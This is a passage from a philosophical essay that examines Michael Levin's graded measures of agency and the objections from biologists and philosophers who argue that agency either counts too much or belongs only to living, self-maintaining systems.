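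But Levin doesn't apply the thermos test evenly. On the same page, he credits the bowling ball with a tiny goal of its own, because a roller-coaster designer has to get the car up the hill but can trust it to come down unaided. A designer can also trust a thermos to keep coffee warm unaided, and we can already predict the ball's descent from mechanics, so the standard that excludes the thermos should exclude the ball too.

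Levin thinks scientists worry too much about placing systems too far right on the spectrum and too little about the opposite mistake. He has in mind Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do. He calls the unwarranted fear of attributing too much agency "teleophobia". For instance, a biologist who assumes gene networks are mere hardware will never try to train them, although simulated ones can learn.

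People are also less likely to notice when they underestimate a system than when they overestimate it, which is another reason to take this mistake seriously. Arguing with a thermostat fails at once, but rewiring a system that could have learned may succeed, slowly and at great expense, without anyone discovering that there was an easier way. This is a good reason to try tools that seem too sophisticated for the system, though not a reason to expect them to work. Levin and Resnik say that researchers need experimental support either to claim a mental description or to rule one out.

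### Why the position depends on the observer

Levin calls a system's place on the spectrum an empirical question, because an observer has to try the tools to find out how well they work. Knowing what a system is made of, or whether it evolved or came from a factory, isn't enough to place it. In the interview he applied this to the weather. He doesn't claim that a hurricane has any kind of mind, but he says he doesn't know, because nobody has tested whether one shows habituation, the simple form of learning in which a response to a repeated stimulus fades.

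A system's place on the spectrum can also change when the system itself has not, because a better theory or a new instrument can make one tool achieve more for the same effort. A pigeon would move to the left if neural control ever took less effort than training. This is an odd result for a measure of agency, because the pigeon would be just as good at learning as before.

Levin accepts the oddity and says that a system's placement depends on the observer, partly because observers differ in skill. An observer who doesn't know which problem a system is solving will underestimate how well it solves it. According to the Tufts University page, anyone who estimates a system's intelligence is therefore taking an IQ test too. The observer's instruments also matter, and Levin argues that physicists find mechanisms and never minds because they use voltmeters and rulers, while detecting a mind takes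 another mind.

Observers also differ in what they want. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2025), Levin gives the example of an orthopaedic surgeon and a psychoanalyst. The surgeon should treat a patient's body as a simple machine, because hammers and chisels work well on bones. The psychoanalyst should treat the same patient as a free agent in search of meaning. Levin thinks each approach is right for its purpose.

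If a skilled trainer teaches a novice, the two will probably agree about where to place the dog on the spectrum. Teaching will not bring the surgeon and the psychoanalyst to the same placement, because they have different aims. A placement can therefore be repeatable only if it comes with a task, such as repairing this hip or relieving this patient's grief. In the 2025 essay, Levin similarly urges researchers to specify every time where on the spectrum they plan to approach a system, and to limit the claim to that piece of research.

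The Tufts page is less consistent on this point. It first defines a system's level of cognition as the highest level that it is helpful to attribute when predicting, controlling or communicating with the system, and then as the level of the most efficient model that the observer can apply. These definitions lead to different levels for the patient with a broken hip. The most efficient model for the repair is mechanical, which puts the patient at the left. The highest helpful level is that of a person who can follow reasons, since the surgeon has to explain the operation and obtain consent. The highest-level definition fits the ordinary belief that a patient is no less of an agent on the operating table. The efficiency definition fits the ratio and Levin's remarks about the surgeon.

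By 2025 Levin had drawn a more general conclusion, that cognitive and mechanical terms are both proposed protocols for interacting with a system, not claims about what it is. To call a cell intelligent is to recommend using the tools of behavioural science on cells, and other people can then see how well those tools work. In 2026 Levin and Resnik applied the same view to goals. For them, a goal exists whenever tools built around goals, such as control theory, work well for predicting and controlling the system.

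This makes disputes about agency easier to settle in the laboratory, but it also changes what they are about. Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system with the capacity to promote its goals, and a system seems to have a capacity whether or not anyone is trying to influence it. A wild dog that no human has ever met can still learn from rewards. Levin could reply that other animals and the dog itself count as observers, which his framework allows. Even so, it seems more natural to say that the tools work because the dog can learn than the other way round.

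### Control as well as prediction

Dennett's three stances roughly match parts of the spectrum, with the physical stance near the clock and the intentional stance near people who can be persuaded by argument. But Dennett judged a description by whether it helps someone predict a system, while Levin also wants it to help someone change the system.

Predicting a system and controlling it are different abilities. Astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them, while a dog trainer can reliably get a dog to sit without being able to predict which muscles it will use or in what order. A test based on control therefore favours descriptions that identify something an experimenter can alter, such as a set point, a reward or a belief.

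This gives Levin a quick answer to the case of Dennett's lectern. Attributing to the lectern a belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world gives us no way to control it, because the lectern would not move if we told it that the centre was now in another city.

The word "control" is less suitable at the right-hand end of the spectrum. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin said that dealing with highly persuadable systems looks more like friendship or love, and that influence runs in both directions. A molecular biologist is usually unchanged by an experiment, while someone who enters a conversation in good faith has to be willing to be wrong. Levin said he stresses engineering partly because biologists and bioengineers would not listen to talk of psychoanalysis.

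The ratio does not account for interveners who change their own minds. Suppose a doctor tries to persuade a patient to have an operation, listens to the patient's reasons for refusing, and concludes that the patient is right. The doctor has gained no control over the patient's behaviour, so by this measure the effort seems wasted. Yet Levin puts this kind of exchange at the top of the scale. The ratio works best when the intervener already knows what result to aim for and will not change their mind.

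### How the two measures fit together

For Levin and Resnik, the light cone marks out an agent by the size of its goals, and the spectrum provides tools for influencing that agent. A biologist could use the cone to describe the goal of a regenerating limb and the spectrum to decide how to change it.

Levin expects the two measures to rise together. When Lex Fridman asked whether persuadability was a synonym for intelligence, Levin replied that they were "definitely correlated", and added that what grows along the continuum is the cognitive light cone. He offered no data for the correlation, but there is reason to expect one, because each method of persuasion seems to require a cone of at least a certain size. Training by reward works only if the animal's memory can link an action to what followed it, and an argument about pensions works only on someone who can think about old age.

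However, a large cone doesn't guarantee that the more sophisticated tools will work. Imagine a device that kept the average temperature of the whole Earth at a set point. Its goal would span the planet, but an engineer could change it with a dial, as with a bedroom thermostat. A fanatic may plan for the next century and reject every argument against the plan. Reasons can also work on an agent with a small cone. A small child who thinks no further ahead than bedtime can understand why it is a bad idea to touch a hot stove.

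Levin's remark about decisions on the Tufts page comes closest to connecting the measures. He suggests that how much an event is a decision is proportional to the size of its "informational light cone", the spread of events in space and time that an observer must consider to understand and manage it best. The fall of a bowling ball depends on forces acting on it here and now, but to understand why someone has resigned from a job, an observer may need to know about a quarrel last year and a plan for next year.

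This connects the spectrum's concern with efficient management to the light cone's axes of space and time. But the cone in the remark contains the events an observer has to take into account, while the cognitive light cone encloses the system's own largest goal. The two can differ widely. A person reaching for a glass of water has a goal a few seconds and half a metre away, even if an observer has to go back to a salty meal the night before to explain the thirst. "Proportional" also can't be taken literally until someone says how to measure both quantities.

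Levin does not appear to have given a rule for converting a position on the spectrum into a cone size, or the reverse. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a cone has several dimensions and a position on the spectrum changes with the task and the observer. In the 2025 interview, Levin said he was writing a second version of TAME to formalise these ideas carefully, especially the use of experiments to find a system's place on the spectrum. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* list, which runs into autumn 2026, includes a 2025 paper by Levin and Resnik with the framework's full name in its title, but no title on the list is presented as a second version.

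## The objection that the measures count too much as an agent

Both of Levin's measures count a thermostat as an agent, though a very simple one. Many biologists and philosophers think a theory of agency that includes thermostats is mistaken. The most thorough objection comes from within biology, and under it bacteria and plants would not count as agents either.

### Goals as something to explain

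James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, and Richard Gawne argue in *Biological agency* (2025) that agency is an empty concept for most of the living world. They mainly criticize a group that includes the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, who hold that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity. DiFrisco and Gawne take this group to believe that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the capacity. They also criticize Levin for openly encouraging the comparison between cells and minds.

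DiFrisco and Gawne first argue that goal-directed behaviour needs an explanation and does not provide one. Suppose a biologist says that a wound closes because the organism has agency and pursues the goal of healing. This doesn't show which cells will move, in what order, or why some wounds fail to heal. The usual account explains more because it describes clotting, inflammation, cell division and the rebuilding of tissue, along with the signals that start and stop each stage. Natural selection then explains why these processes tend to keep the animal alive. DiFrisco and Gawne think this leaves nothing for agency to explain.

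Levin can accept most of this. Levin and Resnik say that goal-directed activity will always have an underlying physical mechanism, and that they don't expect any result in their field to conflict with molecular biology. So the objection that he treats agency as a rival to mechanism doesn't apply to him. But he still has to answer the objection that talk of goals adds nothing once the mechanism and its evolutionary history are known.

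The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency, a phenomenon, as a theory. He compares agency to photosynthesis. The word "photosynthesis" may explain nothing beyond what the absorption of light and the movement of electrons explain, but it names a real process that biologists want to understand. Ball thinks agency also names something that organisms do, and that it too has mechanisms.

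Ball adds that natural selection explains why hares run from foxes, but not which way a particular hare will turn, or how that choice depends on the terrain and how tired the hare is. This is true, but DiFrisco and Gawne never proposed to explain behaviour by selection alone, and they would leave the hare's turns to neuroscience.

Ball's comparison of agency with photosynthesis is the better reply. Biologists can measure the rate of photosynthesis, list its inputs and outputs, and say which organisms don't do it. But Ball admits in *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), his essay about the same dispute, that agency has no theory of this kind. His reply shows that agency could be a respectable scientific concept without competing with mechanisms, but it doesn't show that agency is one yet.

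Ball's defence also supports only part of Levin's view. Ball suggests that agency may be the key property that sets living matter apart, so his defence of agency in hares and bacteria doesn't justify counting the thermostat as an agent.

### How to tell what the goal is

DiFrisco and Gawne's argument becomes harder to answer when they ask how anyone knows what a system's goal is. A stem cell usually turns into a specialised cell, so an observer might call this its goal. If the cell dies instead, was death its goal all along? An observer who infers the goal from the outcome can't use the goal to explain the outcome.

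Persistence and plasticity, which Levin and Resnik treat as enough for the simplest agents, don't solve the problem. Animals end up dead from many different starting points and despite many attempts to prevent it, but nobody thinks death is their goal. A frog that jumps comes back to the ground from any height it can reach. DiFrisco and Gawne ask whether being near the ground is therefore a goal of every object with mass.

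They think we can settle such questions only by appealing to natural selection. Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they die soon afterwards. This looks self-destructive, and a biologist has to count offspring to find out whether it is adaptive. On this view, goal-directedness in a simple organism is the same thing as adaptation, because the "goal" of a behaviour is whatever contribution to survival and reproduction caused it to spread.

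The goal of a behaviour can differ from the reason it evolved. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. By changing the light with lamps, an experimenter who knows nothing about how this behaviour evolved can show that the plankton move so as to keep the light around them roughly constant. The behaviour probably spread because of an advantage that goes along with the light level, such as avoiding predators.

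Selection built the mechanism that follows the light, as DiFrisco and Gawne could point out, but where a mechanism came from is a separate question from what state it maintains. The experiment also provides the evidence they demand beyond the usual outcome, because the lamps create conditions in which different possible goals would lead to different movements.

Levin's test of rewriting a set point relies on the same kind of evidence. Levin and Resnik also describe a more demanding kind of agency, which requires a feedback loop like the thermostat's. Death doesn't count as a goal by this standard, because no part of an animal compares its present condition with being dead and acts to reduce the difference. The falling frog doesn't meet the standard either, because gravity doesn't measure the frog's height.

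The looser test of persistence and plasticity lets in a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls to the bottom from wherever someone releases it, and returns there after a nudge. If the bowl is full of thick syrup, so that the marble never overshoots, its position *x* changes roughly as

d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* − *s*)

where *s* is the bottom of the bowl and *k* is a positive constant. A well-insulated room obeys the same equation if it has a heating and cooling system that works harder the further the temperature *x* is from the set point *s*. Someone who saw only the two graphs could not tell which came from the marble.

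The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition called orthogonality to exclude cases like the marble, whose behaviour follows from a simple physical law. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, but the two examples suggest a way to understand it. In the room, an engineer can cut a wire and leave the air cold with the heating off, because the temperature and the heating can vary independently. Nobody can separate the marble's position from the force that moves it in this way, because its position on the slope alone determines that force.

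Without a condition like this, Levin's definition excludes little, but if he added one, he would have to stop attributing a tiny goal to a bowling ball.

### A word borrowed from psychology

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that "agent" takes its meaning from how people talk about one another. It belongs with words such as intention, belief, freedom and deliberation, and they don't see what those words could mean for a bacterium. In their view, biologists who call bacteria agents are bringing in psychology without admitting it.

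Critics suspect that a human bias makes the idea of such widespread agency attractive. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing, bullying or helping one another. In later experiments, people were more likely to accept statements such as "the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light" when they had only about three seconds to answer. With more time, many of the same people rejected them.

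In the essay for Quanta Magazine, Sultan answers that DiFrisco and Gawne have misunderstood the proposal. She describes agency as a physical outcome of natural processes that expresses "neither conscious desire nor intentionality", and thinks researchers can test for it. This is a good defence of her own position, because her account of agency leaves out psychology. Levin can't use the same defence, because he wants biologists to apply psychological terms to cells without quotation marks.

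Levin gives the same defence he gave with Dennett in 2020, and Ball repeats it. Calling a cell cognitive means that it uses information to do things such as preserve itself. The aim is to place human cognition among other natural processes rather than to raise cells to the level of people. Ball takes the objection as a warning and agrees that nobody has evidence that all organisms choose on the basis of desires. He objects only to settling the matter by definition.

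Ball is right that a word's history doesn't decide where it can be used. "Work" and "force" described human effort before physicists gave them exact meanings. But the physicists succeeded by dropping the human associations, so saying that a falling rock does work doesn't imply that it gets tired. Levin wants to keep some of the human associations of psychological words, because they would lead a biologist to try training a tissue. He therefore has to show which parts of each word's meaning apply to cells.

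Levin has a better answer to the film of the triangles. Ball says its viewers correctly detect agency but place it in the triangles instead of in Heider and Simmel, who planned the movements to suggest a story. Levin could add that an experiment would correct the mistake. He and Resnik say observers detect agency best by disturbing a system and seeing what it does. A fox chasing a hare will go round a fence put in its way, while a triangle in a finished film takes the same path at every showing. The bias towards seeing agency is a reason to distrust first impressions, but it doesn't count against such experiments.

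### Whether agency predicts anything

The most practical complaint is that agency leads to no testable predictions. Experimenters can change a cell's acidity or remove one of its proteins, but they cannot remove its agency while leaving everything else in place to see whether a wound still heals.

DiFrisco and Gawne also deny that influence from the whole to its parts is evidence of agency. In a nerve cell, proteins called ion channels change the voltage across the cell membrane, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. Biologists understand this loop in detail without supposing that the voltage is an agent. Similarly, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* switches to digesting lactose when glucose runs low. A biologist could call this a decision, but the bacterium is switching between two stable states, and some lifeless chemical mixtures also switch between states.

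The voltage example is uncomfortable for Levin because much of his evidence is electrical. His tadpole experiments show that changing some cells' voltage can affect cells far away, and DiFrisco and Gawne would regard that as just another mechanism.

Levin and Resnik reply that their approach is valuable because it leads to discoveries. Once someone has made a discovery, it is easy to describe in terms of genes and proteins, but knowing about the genes and proteins was not enough to make it. They say that the discoveries came from applying ideas from behavioural science to cells. They compare a biologist who insists on the lowest level of description to someone who denies that algorithms exist and tries to understand a computer using only the equations for its electric currents.

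This is a fair answer to the claim that the agency perspective is unproductive, but an idea can lead to a discovery without being true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists kept the ring structure, but the snake is not part of their theory of benzene.

DiFrisco and Gawne also want a comparison that shows what the concept of agency can do for research that existing ideas can't do better. Levin's cancer work doesn't meet this challenge, because its best new prediction came from a model of chemical signals. The leg that regrew after a one-day treatment is a stronger case, but it also lacks that comparison.

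Talk of goals can also mislead research. In Bourrat and Barron's example, biologists once thought that the role of worker honey bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, and this hid how much the workers collectively control her. Levin worries about "teleophobia", but Bourrat and Barron answer that "teleophilia", attributing goals to everything, does at least as much harm.

DiFrisco and Gawne accept that psychological explanations could be useful in biology if they produced predictions that others could check against data. Levin says much the same about his own claims, so part of the dispute is about how much the existing experiments have shown.

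### Four meanings of "agent"

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at the University of Bristol, is less hostile to agency but doubts that people who use the word always mean something new by it. He told Quanta Magazine that it often seems "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, meaning an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. If a plant has agency only because it grows differently in shade and in sunlight, the claim is true but adds nothing to what botanists already knew.

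Levin's claim is more specific than this, because he and Okasha use the word "plasticity" differently. For Levin and Resnik, it means reaching the same end from different starting points, whereas for Okasha it means that the response varies. A plant that grows larger leaves in shade is plastic in Okasha's sense. Whether it is plastic in Levin's sense depends on whether the larger leaves keep something steady, such as the amount of light the plant captures. A botanist could test this by shading the plant to different degrees, so Levin's claim could be shown to be false.

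Okasha also separates the claim that organisms are agents from the advice to treat them as if they were. Female rats sometimes kill their malformed young. A biologist might say that the mother knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This is a quick way to explain why the behaviour evolved, and it works even if the rat doesn't know or want any of this. The claim that the rat really is an agent concerns what the rat does now, and Okasha points out that it could be true of a rat made in a laboratory, with no evolutionary history.

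Levin's position combines the two. He makes claims about what systems do now, whether they evolved or someone built them, but he defends those claims as one would defend the "as if" version, by pointing to what an observer gains from them.

According to Okasha, the word "agent" has at least four meanings. The least demanding covers anything that does something, as opposed to having something done to it. When a rat moves its paw to a lever, the immediate cause is inside the rat, but when a scientist lifts the paw, the cause is outside. Beating hearts and dividing cells are agents in this sense.

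Researchers in artificial intelligence use "intelligent agent" for anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. The simplest examples only react, while more advanced ones learn, plan and pursue goals. Economists use "rational agent" for anything whose choices are consistent enough to look like an attempt to maximise something. For example, if it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, it should also prefer *A* to *C*. This definition implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent, and researchers have tested rats, pigeons and even insects for this kind of consistency. Philosophers usually reserve "agent" for intentional agents, which act because of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Okasha thinks it is clear that most organisms, including bacteria, are not agents in this last sense.

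Levin's simplest agents are closest to the intelligent agents of computer science, with the added requirement of a goal. A lamp that switches on at dusk senses its environment and responds, but unlike a thermostat, it doesn't correct what it measures. Okasha thinks most people who call organisms agents also use the word in roughly this sense, though it doesn't distinguish whole organisms from their cells or from machines. He suggests that it lacks autonomy, which is central to the view of those who reserve agency for living things.

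The persuadability spectrum, however, covers several of Okasha's meanings of "agent". A wound-up clock is an agent only in the minimal sense, a thermostat is an intelligent agent, and a person who follows an argument is an intentional one. Levin places these cases along one line, whereas Okasha treats them as examples of different meanings. A single line would make sense if each meaning added something to the one before, but the economists' meaning, which requires consistent preferences, doesn't fit. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea doesn't meet that requirement, yet still has beliefs and desires.

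### The thermostat

These distinctions make it easier to judge the objection that if a thermostat is an agent, the word "agent" no longer marks a useful distinction. A thermostat is a standard example of an agent in the sense used in artificial intelligence, so calling it one in that sense should not be controversial. It would be absurd to call it an agent in the philosophers' sense, but Levin doesn't do this, since he too thinks it is a mistake to credit a thermostat with hopes.

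Someone could show that a system is an agent in an undemanding sense and then draw a conclusion that requires a demanding one. Turning down a thermostat, for example, doesn't wrong it in the way that breaking a promise to a friend wrongs the friend. Levin's use of the word "agent" for both makes this mistake easier, and it could be a serious one when the system is an AI.

Including thermostats is much less of a problem for measuring degrees of agency than for deciding what to call an agent. Everything has a temperature, ice as well as steam, and nobody complains that this makes the concept too broad. A measure of agency could likewise give a thermostat a score and still be informative, as long as it scored a dog far higher, as Levin's measures do.

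The comparison with temperature has a limit, because two people with good thermometers will get the same reading. If different observers can't agree on a system's grade of agency, giving almost everything a grade becomes a serious fault. The label "agent" would exclude very little, and the grades would not reliably distinguish the systems it includes.

### A strict mark of the cognitive

The philosopher Fred Adams wants a sharp line between what has cognition and what doesn't. In 2018 he argued that biologists who speak of cognition in plants and bacteria are talking about something else. His argument is about cognition, not agency, but it applies to Levin, who uses mental terms for both. Matthew Sims, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, sets out the argument and replies to it in *A Continuum of Intentionality*.

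Adams starts from intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. Adams holds that a process is cognitive only if it involves states with conceptual content, which can be true or false of the world.

Adams uses temperature as an example. The temperature of the air in a room depends on the average energy of its moving molecules, so a person who senses that the room is getting warmer also senses that this energy is rising, even if they have never heard of molecules. But they can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. A thought represents its subject in one particular way, while a sensation carries all the information that comes with the signal. Adams counts only the thought as cognitive. By this standard a thermostat has no cognition, because nothing in it could distinguish "the room is cold" from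 "the molecules are slow". Adams says the same of bacteria and plants, which he thinks respond to information in hardwired ways.

Adams does not object when biologists use such words figuratively. He thinks they do harm when they mean the words literally, because they are then using "cognition" for something other than what cognitive scientists study.

Sims replies that cognitive scientists study many things that fail Adams's test, such as how a baseball player catches a high ball. The player can reach the ball by running so that it stays steady in the field of view, without calculating where it will land. This takes perception and skilled movement but no concepts. Adams could say that only part of cognitive science is about cognition, but he would then need to identify that part without relying on his own definition.

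This defeats Adams's appeal to what scientists do, although it doesn't show that bacteria have cognition. Sims recognises that he must explain what bacteria and people have in common. He accepts that intentionality is the mark of the cognitive, but argues that it comes in degrees, according to how far into the future an organism's internal states are directed. Suppose that condition *A* is regularly followed by condition *B*, and that an organism has learned this or its ancestors evolved to exploit it. If the organism detects *A* and prepares for *B*, its internal state is about something that hasn't happened yet.

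Some very simple organisms pass this test. *E. coli* can turn down its oxygen-based metabolism before oxygen runs short, and slime moulds can anticipate dry spells that come at regular intervals. The plant common purslane grows away from neighbours that would later compete with it for light. Adams would probably call these elaborate reflexes. But when the bacterium prepares for an oxygen shortage that never comes, that is at least a little like being wrong.

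Sims cites Levin's 2019 paper in support, and his scale resembles the upper half of the cognitive light cone, where height shows how far ahead a system can look. But his scale includes much less. Sims excludes simple reflexes, which respond to a change only after it happens. He excludes a moon that slows as it nears the farthest point of its orbit, because Newton's laws explain the slowing and the moon has learned nothing. He even excludes a robot that learns to anticipate, because its parts don't depend on one another for survival as an organism's do.

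An ordinary thermostat would score nothing on Sims's scale, because it isn't alive and reacts only once the room is too cold. Sims defends bacterial cognition against Adams without attributing cognition to thermostats. Many things are not on his scale at all, so cognition can come in degrees even if most of the universe has none.

### The argument from continuity

Levin thinks the natural history of minds supports a more inclusive view. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* denies that any bright line separates true cognition from "just physics", and *Bioelectric networks*, a paper on the electrical signals that cells use to build bodies, describes the framework as fundamentally grounded in "the continuity hypothesis". The argument has four steps:

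1. Adult humans are agents.
2. Evolution led from chemistry to humans through a long series of small changes, and each human develops from a single cell in the same gradual way.
3. None of these changes creates agency.
4. Therefore agency was present to some degree throughout.

Levin adds that if bioengineers can combine living and artificial parts in any proportion, they can fill whatever gaps evolution left between kinds of things. A line between agents and everything else would then have to divide a series of hybrids, each hardly different from the next.

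The second step is well supported, at least in outline. The trouble lies between the third and the fourth, because a smooth series can start at zero. Let *a*(*t*) be the amount of agency at time *t*, and suppose that

*a*(*t*) = 0 up to time *t*₀, and *a*(*t*) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀) after it

with *k* a positive constant. This quantity never jumps. Between any two moments that are close together it changes very little, and yet it begins at nothing and can grow as large as anyone likes.

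If the third step means that no small change creates a large amount of agency, it is true in this example, but the conclusion is still false. The conclusion follows only if the third step means that no change ever leads from no agency to the slightest trace of it. A critic of Levin denies this, so the argument would be circular.

This stronger reading also works in reverse. If simple chemicals have no agency, and no later change creates any, then adult humans have none either. This reasoning is as good as Levin's and differs only in its starting point. He starts from our confidence that people are agents, but most of us are also fairly confident that a beaker of salt water is not an agent.

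DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point about birds. Flight evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but saying that those dinosaurs could already fly to a lesser degree only describes them in terms of what their descendants later did. It doesn't explain how flight arose. Ball agrees that some properties can't usefully be extended back to ancestors in this way. He says it would be pointless to call the first single-celled organisms multicellular "in groups of 1". He thinks agency is different because it has workable definitions that don't involve conscious deliberation. That may justify calling a bacterium an agent, but the reason would then be that it meets the definition, rather than that agency evolved gradually.

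A gradual cause can also have a sudden effect. Ball compares agency to the melting of ice to show that a property can be real even though it arises from molecules. But ice that warms steadily from −20°C stays solid until it reaches 0°C, and then melts. Evolution and development could likewise proceed by small changes and still produce agency fairly suddenly, for instance when a set of chemical reactions first formed a loop that corrected its own errors.

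Levin's definition allows for zero agency, because it excludes a lump of granite. The early Earth had rock and, at some point, no control loops, so on his account the world must have gone from no agency to a little. Levin could avoid this by giving all matter tiny goals, as he does with the bowling ball, but then he would have to count the granite as an agent too.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. Nobody can name the minute at which an embryo becomes an agent, just as nobody can name the minute at which dusk becomes night. A scale avoids the arbitrary line that a yes-or-no concept of agency forces people to draw, which is a good reason to measure agency by degrees. Levin doesn't need more than this for either of his measures, since both would work even if some things scored zero.

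Levin replies to those who find a thermostat too trivial to count as an agent that minimal goal pursuit is the hydrogen atom of agency. Hydrogen usually has only a single proton in its nucleus, and it can't form the long chains that make carbon so important to life, but it is still an atom. Physicists also learned a great deal about other atoms by working out hydrogen first. The comparison shows that a very simple thing can still belong to a class, and that the simplest member may be the best one to study.

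Placing thermostats and people on the same scale doesn't establish that they belong to the same class. Chemists group hydrogen with carbon because a single theory of nuclei and electrons predicts how both behave. Levin has only a sketch of such a theory for agency. In 2019 he proposed that evolution led from simple homeostasis to infotaxis (moving so as to gain information), then to memory, anticipation, measurement and prediction over larger distances and times, and finally to the large goals of whole systems. If researchers could show how each stage is built from the one before, there would be strong reason to consider the thermostat's feedback loop the simplest case of what people do.

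Even then, the comparison would not support the idea that agency exists at every scale, however small, since a hydrogen atom contains an electron, which is not itself an atom.

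## The view that only living, self-maintaining systems are agents

Some theoretical biologists would accept Levin's comparison with hydrogen but put a living cell in the thermostat's place. They think agency is real, may come in degrees and is present in bacteria, but that it begins with life. The idea behind this view is that the parts of an organism produce one another for the sake of the whole, whereas the wheels of a clock only turn one another. Aristotle and Kant both recognised this about organisms, as the philosopher Matthew Segall points out in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024).

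On this view, Levin's measures leave out where a system's goals come from and whether reaching them makes any difference to the system itself.

### Goals that come from staying alive

Johannes Jaeger, a systems biologist and philosopher in Vienna, defends this position in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He contrasts organisms with algorithms in three ways: organisms make themselves, don't separate software from hardware, and face a world where most problems are not well defined. He uses "algorithm" broadly, to include language models and the software of self-driving cars.

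Biologists call self-manufacture autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism makes chains of amino acids, which fold into working proteins only if the acidity and salt levels inside the cell are right. Some of these proteins sit in the cell membrane and keep those levels right by pumping substances in and out. Others run the metabolism that makes the chains. Jaeger calls this organisational closure because everything that directs the cell's chemistry is a product of that chemistry, although the cell still needs food and energy from outside.

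Like a cell, a hurricane or a candle flame keeps its form by using up energy. But a cell also uses part of its energy to build the structures that direct how it uses the rest. Levin leaves open whether a hurricane has any kind of mind until someone tests it for learning. For Jaeger, its lack of closure is enough to rule it out as an agent.

A cell falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself, so things can be good or bad for it. Jaeger argues that this gives every organism a first goal, to stay alive, which nobody assigned to it. An agent must also act in ways that suit its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims toward sugar. Neither the goal nor the action requires thought or intention.

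A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C, but it doesn't need the room's warmth to keep existing. If its sensor breaks, someone has to replace it. The human body also regulates its temperature around a set point, but if it gets far too cold, it dies and the regulation stops. Levin treats success in rewriting a set point as the best evidence that a system has a goal, but on Jaeger's view the rewritten target still belongs to whoever wrote it.

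Jaeger makes the same argument about AI agents. Such a program may choose its own intermediate steps, such as testing code before changing it, but its overall aim comes from the people who trained and instructed it. It also doesn't have to work to keep existing. Someone can store the program, erase it and reload it without affecting its performance.

However, a bacterium didn't choose its goals either. Natural selection shaped its preference for sugar, somewhat as training shapes the behaviour of an AI model. An outside origin alone therefore can't disqualify a goal, so Jaeger's argument has to rest on the other difference, that the bacterium's existence depends on achieving its goals.

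This works well for bacteria but less well for people, who often pursue goals that do nothing to keep them alive. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception and explains most cases by the benefit to relatives and other members of the species. But someone who spends an evening on a crossword isn't sacrificing anything, and finishing it has no obvious connection with survival. Jaeger could say that only a being with needs could come to care about crosswords, which may be true, but examples of bacteria finding food don't show it.

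### Code that builds its own reader

Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs and one program can run on many computers. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies proteins, and some of those proteins read the DNA, so the code helps to build the machinery that reads it. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee calls this loop between code and machinery semantic closure. The DNA doesn't specify everything, since how proteins fold also depends on conditions in the cell as a whole.

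The contrast in embodiment doesn't apply neatly to thermostats. Many older ones contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, opening or closing a switch. This device has no software to separate from its hardware, so the contrast in embodiment excludes it only when combined with the contrast in self-manufacture, which applies because the device can't make another strip.

An AI agent fits the contrast much better. Its software can move to another computer, and if it controls a robot, someone else supplied the robot's sensors and motors. In *The Cyborg Myth*, a talk from February 2026, Jaeger answers the objection that the software could run a factory that makes its hardware. Something would then have to make the factory's machines, he argues, and something else would have to make the machines that made those, until a person stepped in from outside.

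This answer seems too quick, because the same regress arises for the cell, whose proteins are made by machinery that itself contains proteins. The cell avoids the regress because its parts produce one another, and a group of factories that made all of one another's parts could avoid it in the same way. In an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026), Jaeger agreed that people might one day build a self-maintaining device, though he said its design would have to differ radically from that of present computers.

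### Deciding what the problem is

The third contrast uses the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because the rules determine which moves are legal in any position, even though the number of possible games is astronomical. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to pick out what matters before it can solve any problem. Jaeger thinks that even a bacterium does this when it distinguishes food from poison, using evolved mechanisms.

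A thermostat responds to only one quantity, and its designer decided that this would be temperature rather than humidity.

Jaeger also places AI agents in a small world, because everything reaches them as data in a format that people have chosen. But a fixed format doesn't make a problem well defined. If a manager asks an AI agent to find out why sales have fallen, the request doesn't include a list of possible answers, and the agent has to work out which records are worth reading. A person's brain also receives signals from the eyes and ears in a limited range of forms, yet that person still lives in a large world.

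Jaeger responds that an organism builds its own senses, whereas an algorithm's interfaces come from outside, and that nothing is relevant to an algorithm because it isn't alive. Both points depend on self-manufacture. The case for reserving agency for living things therefore rests mostly on the contrast in self-manufacture, and the other two contrasts add little without it.

### Jaeger's criticism of TAME

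Jaeger attacked Levin's framework in a 2024 blog post called "Why TAME is lame". Segall calls the post caustic and says its main scientific criticism is that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Segall shares some of Jaeger's concerns but thinks the results from Levin's laboratory justify more testing.

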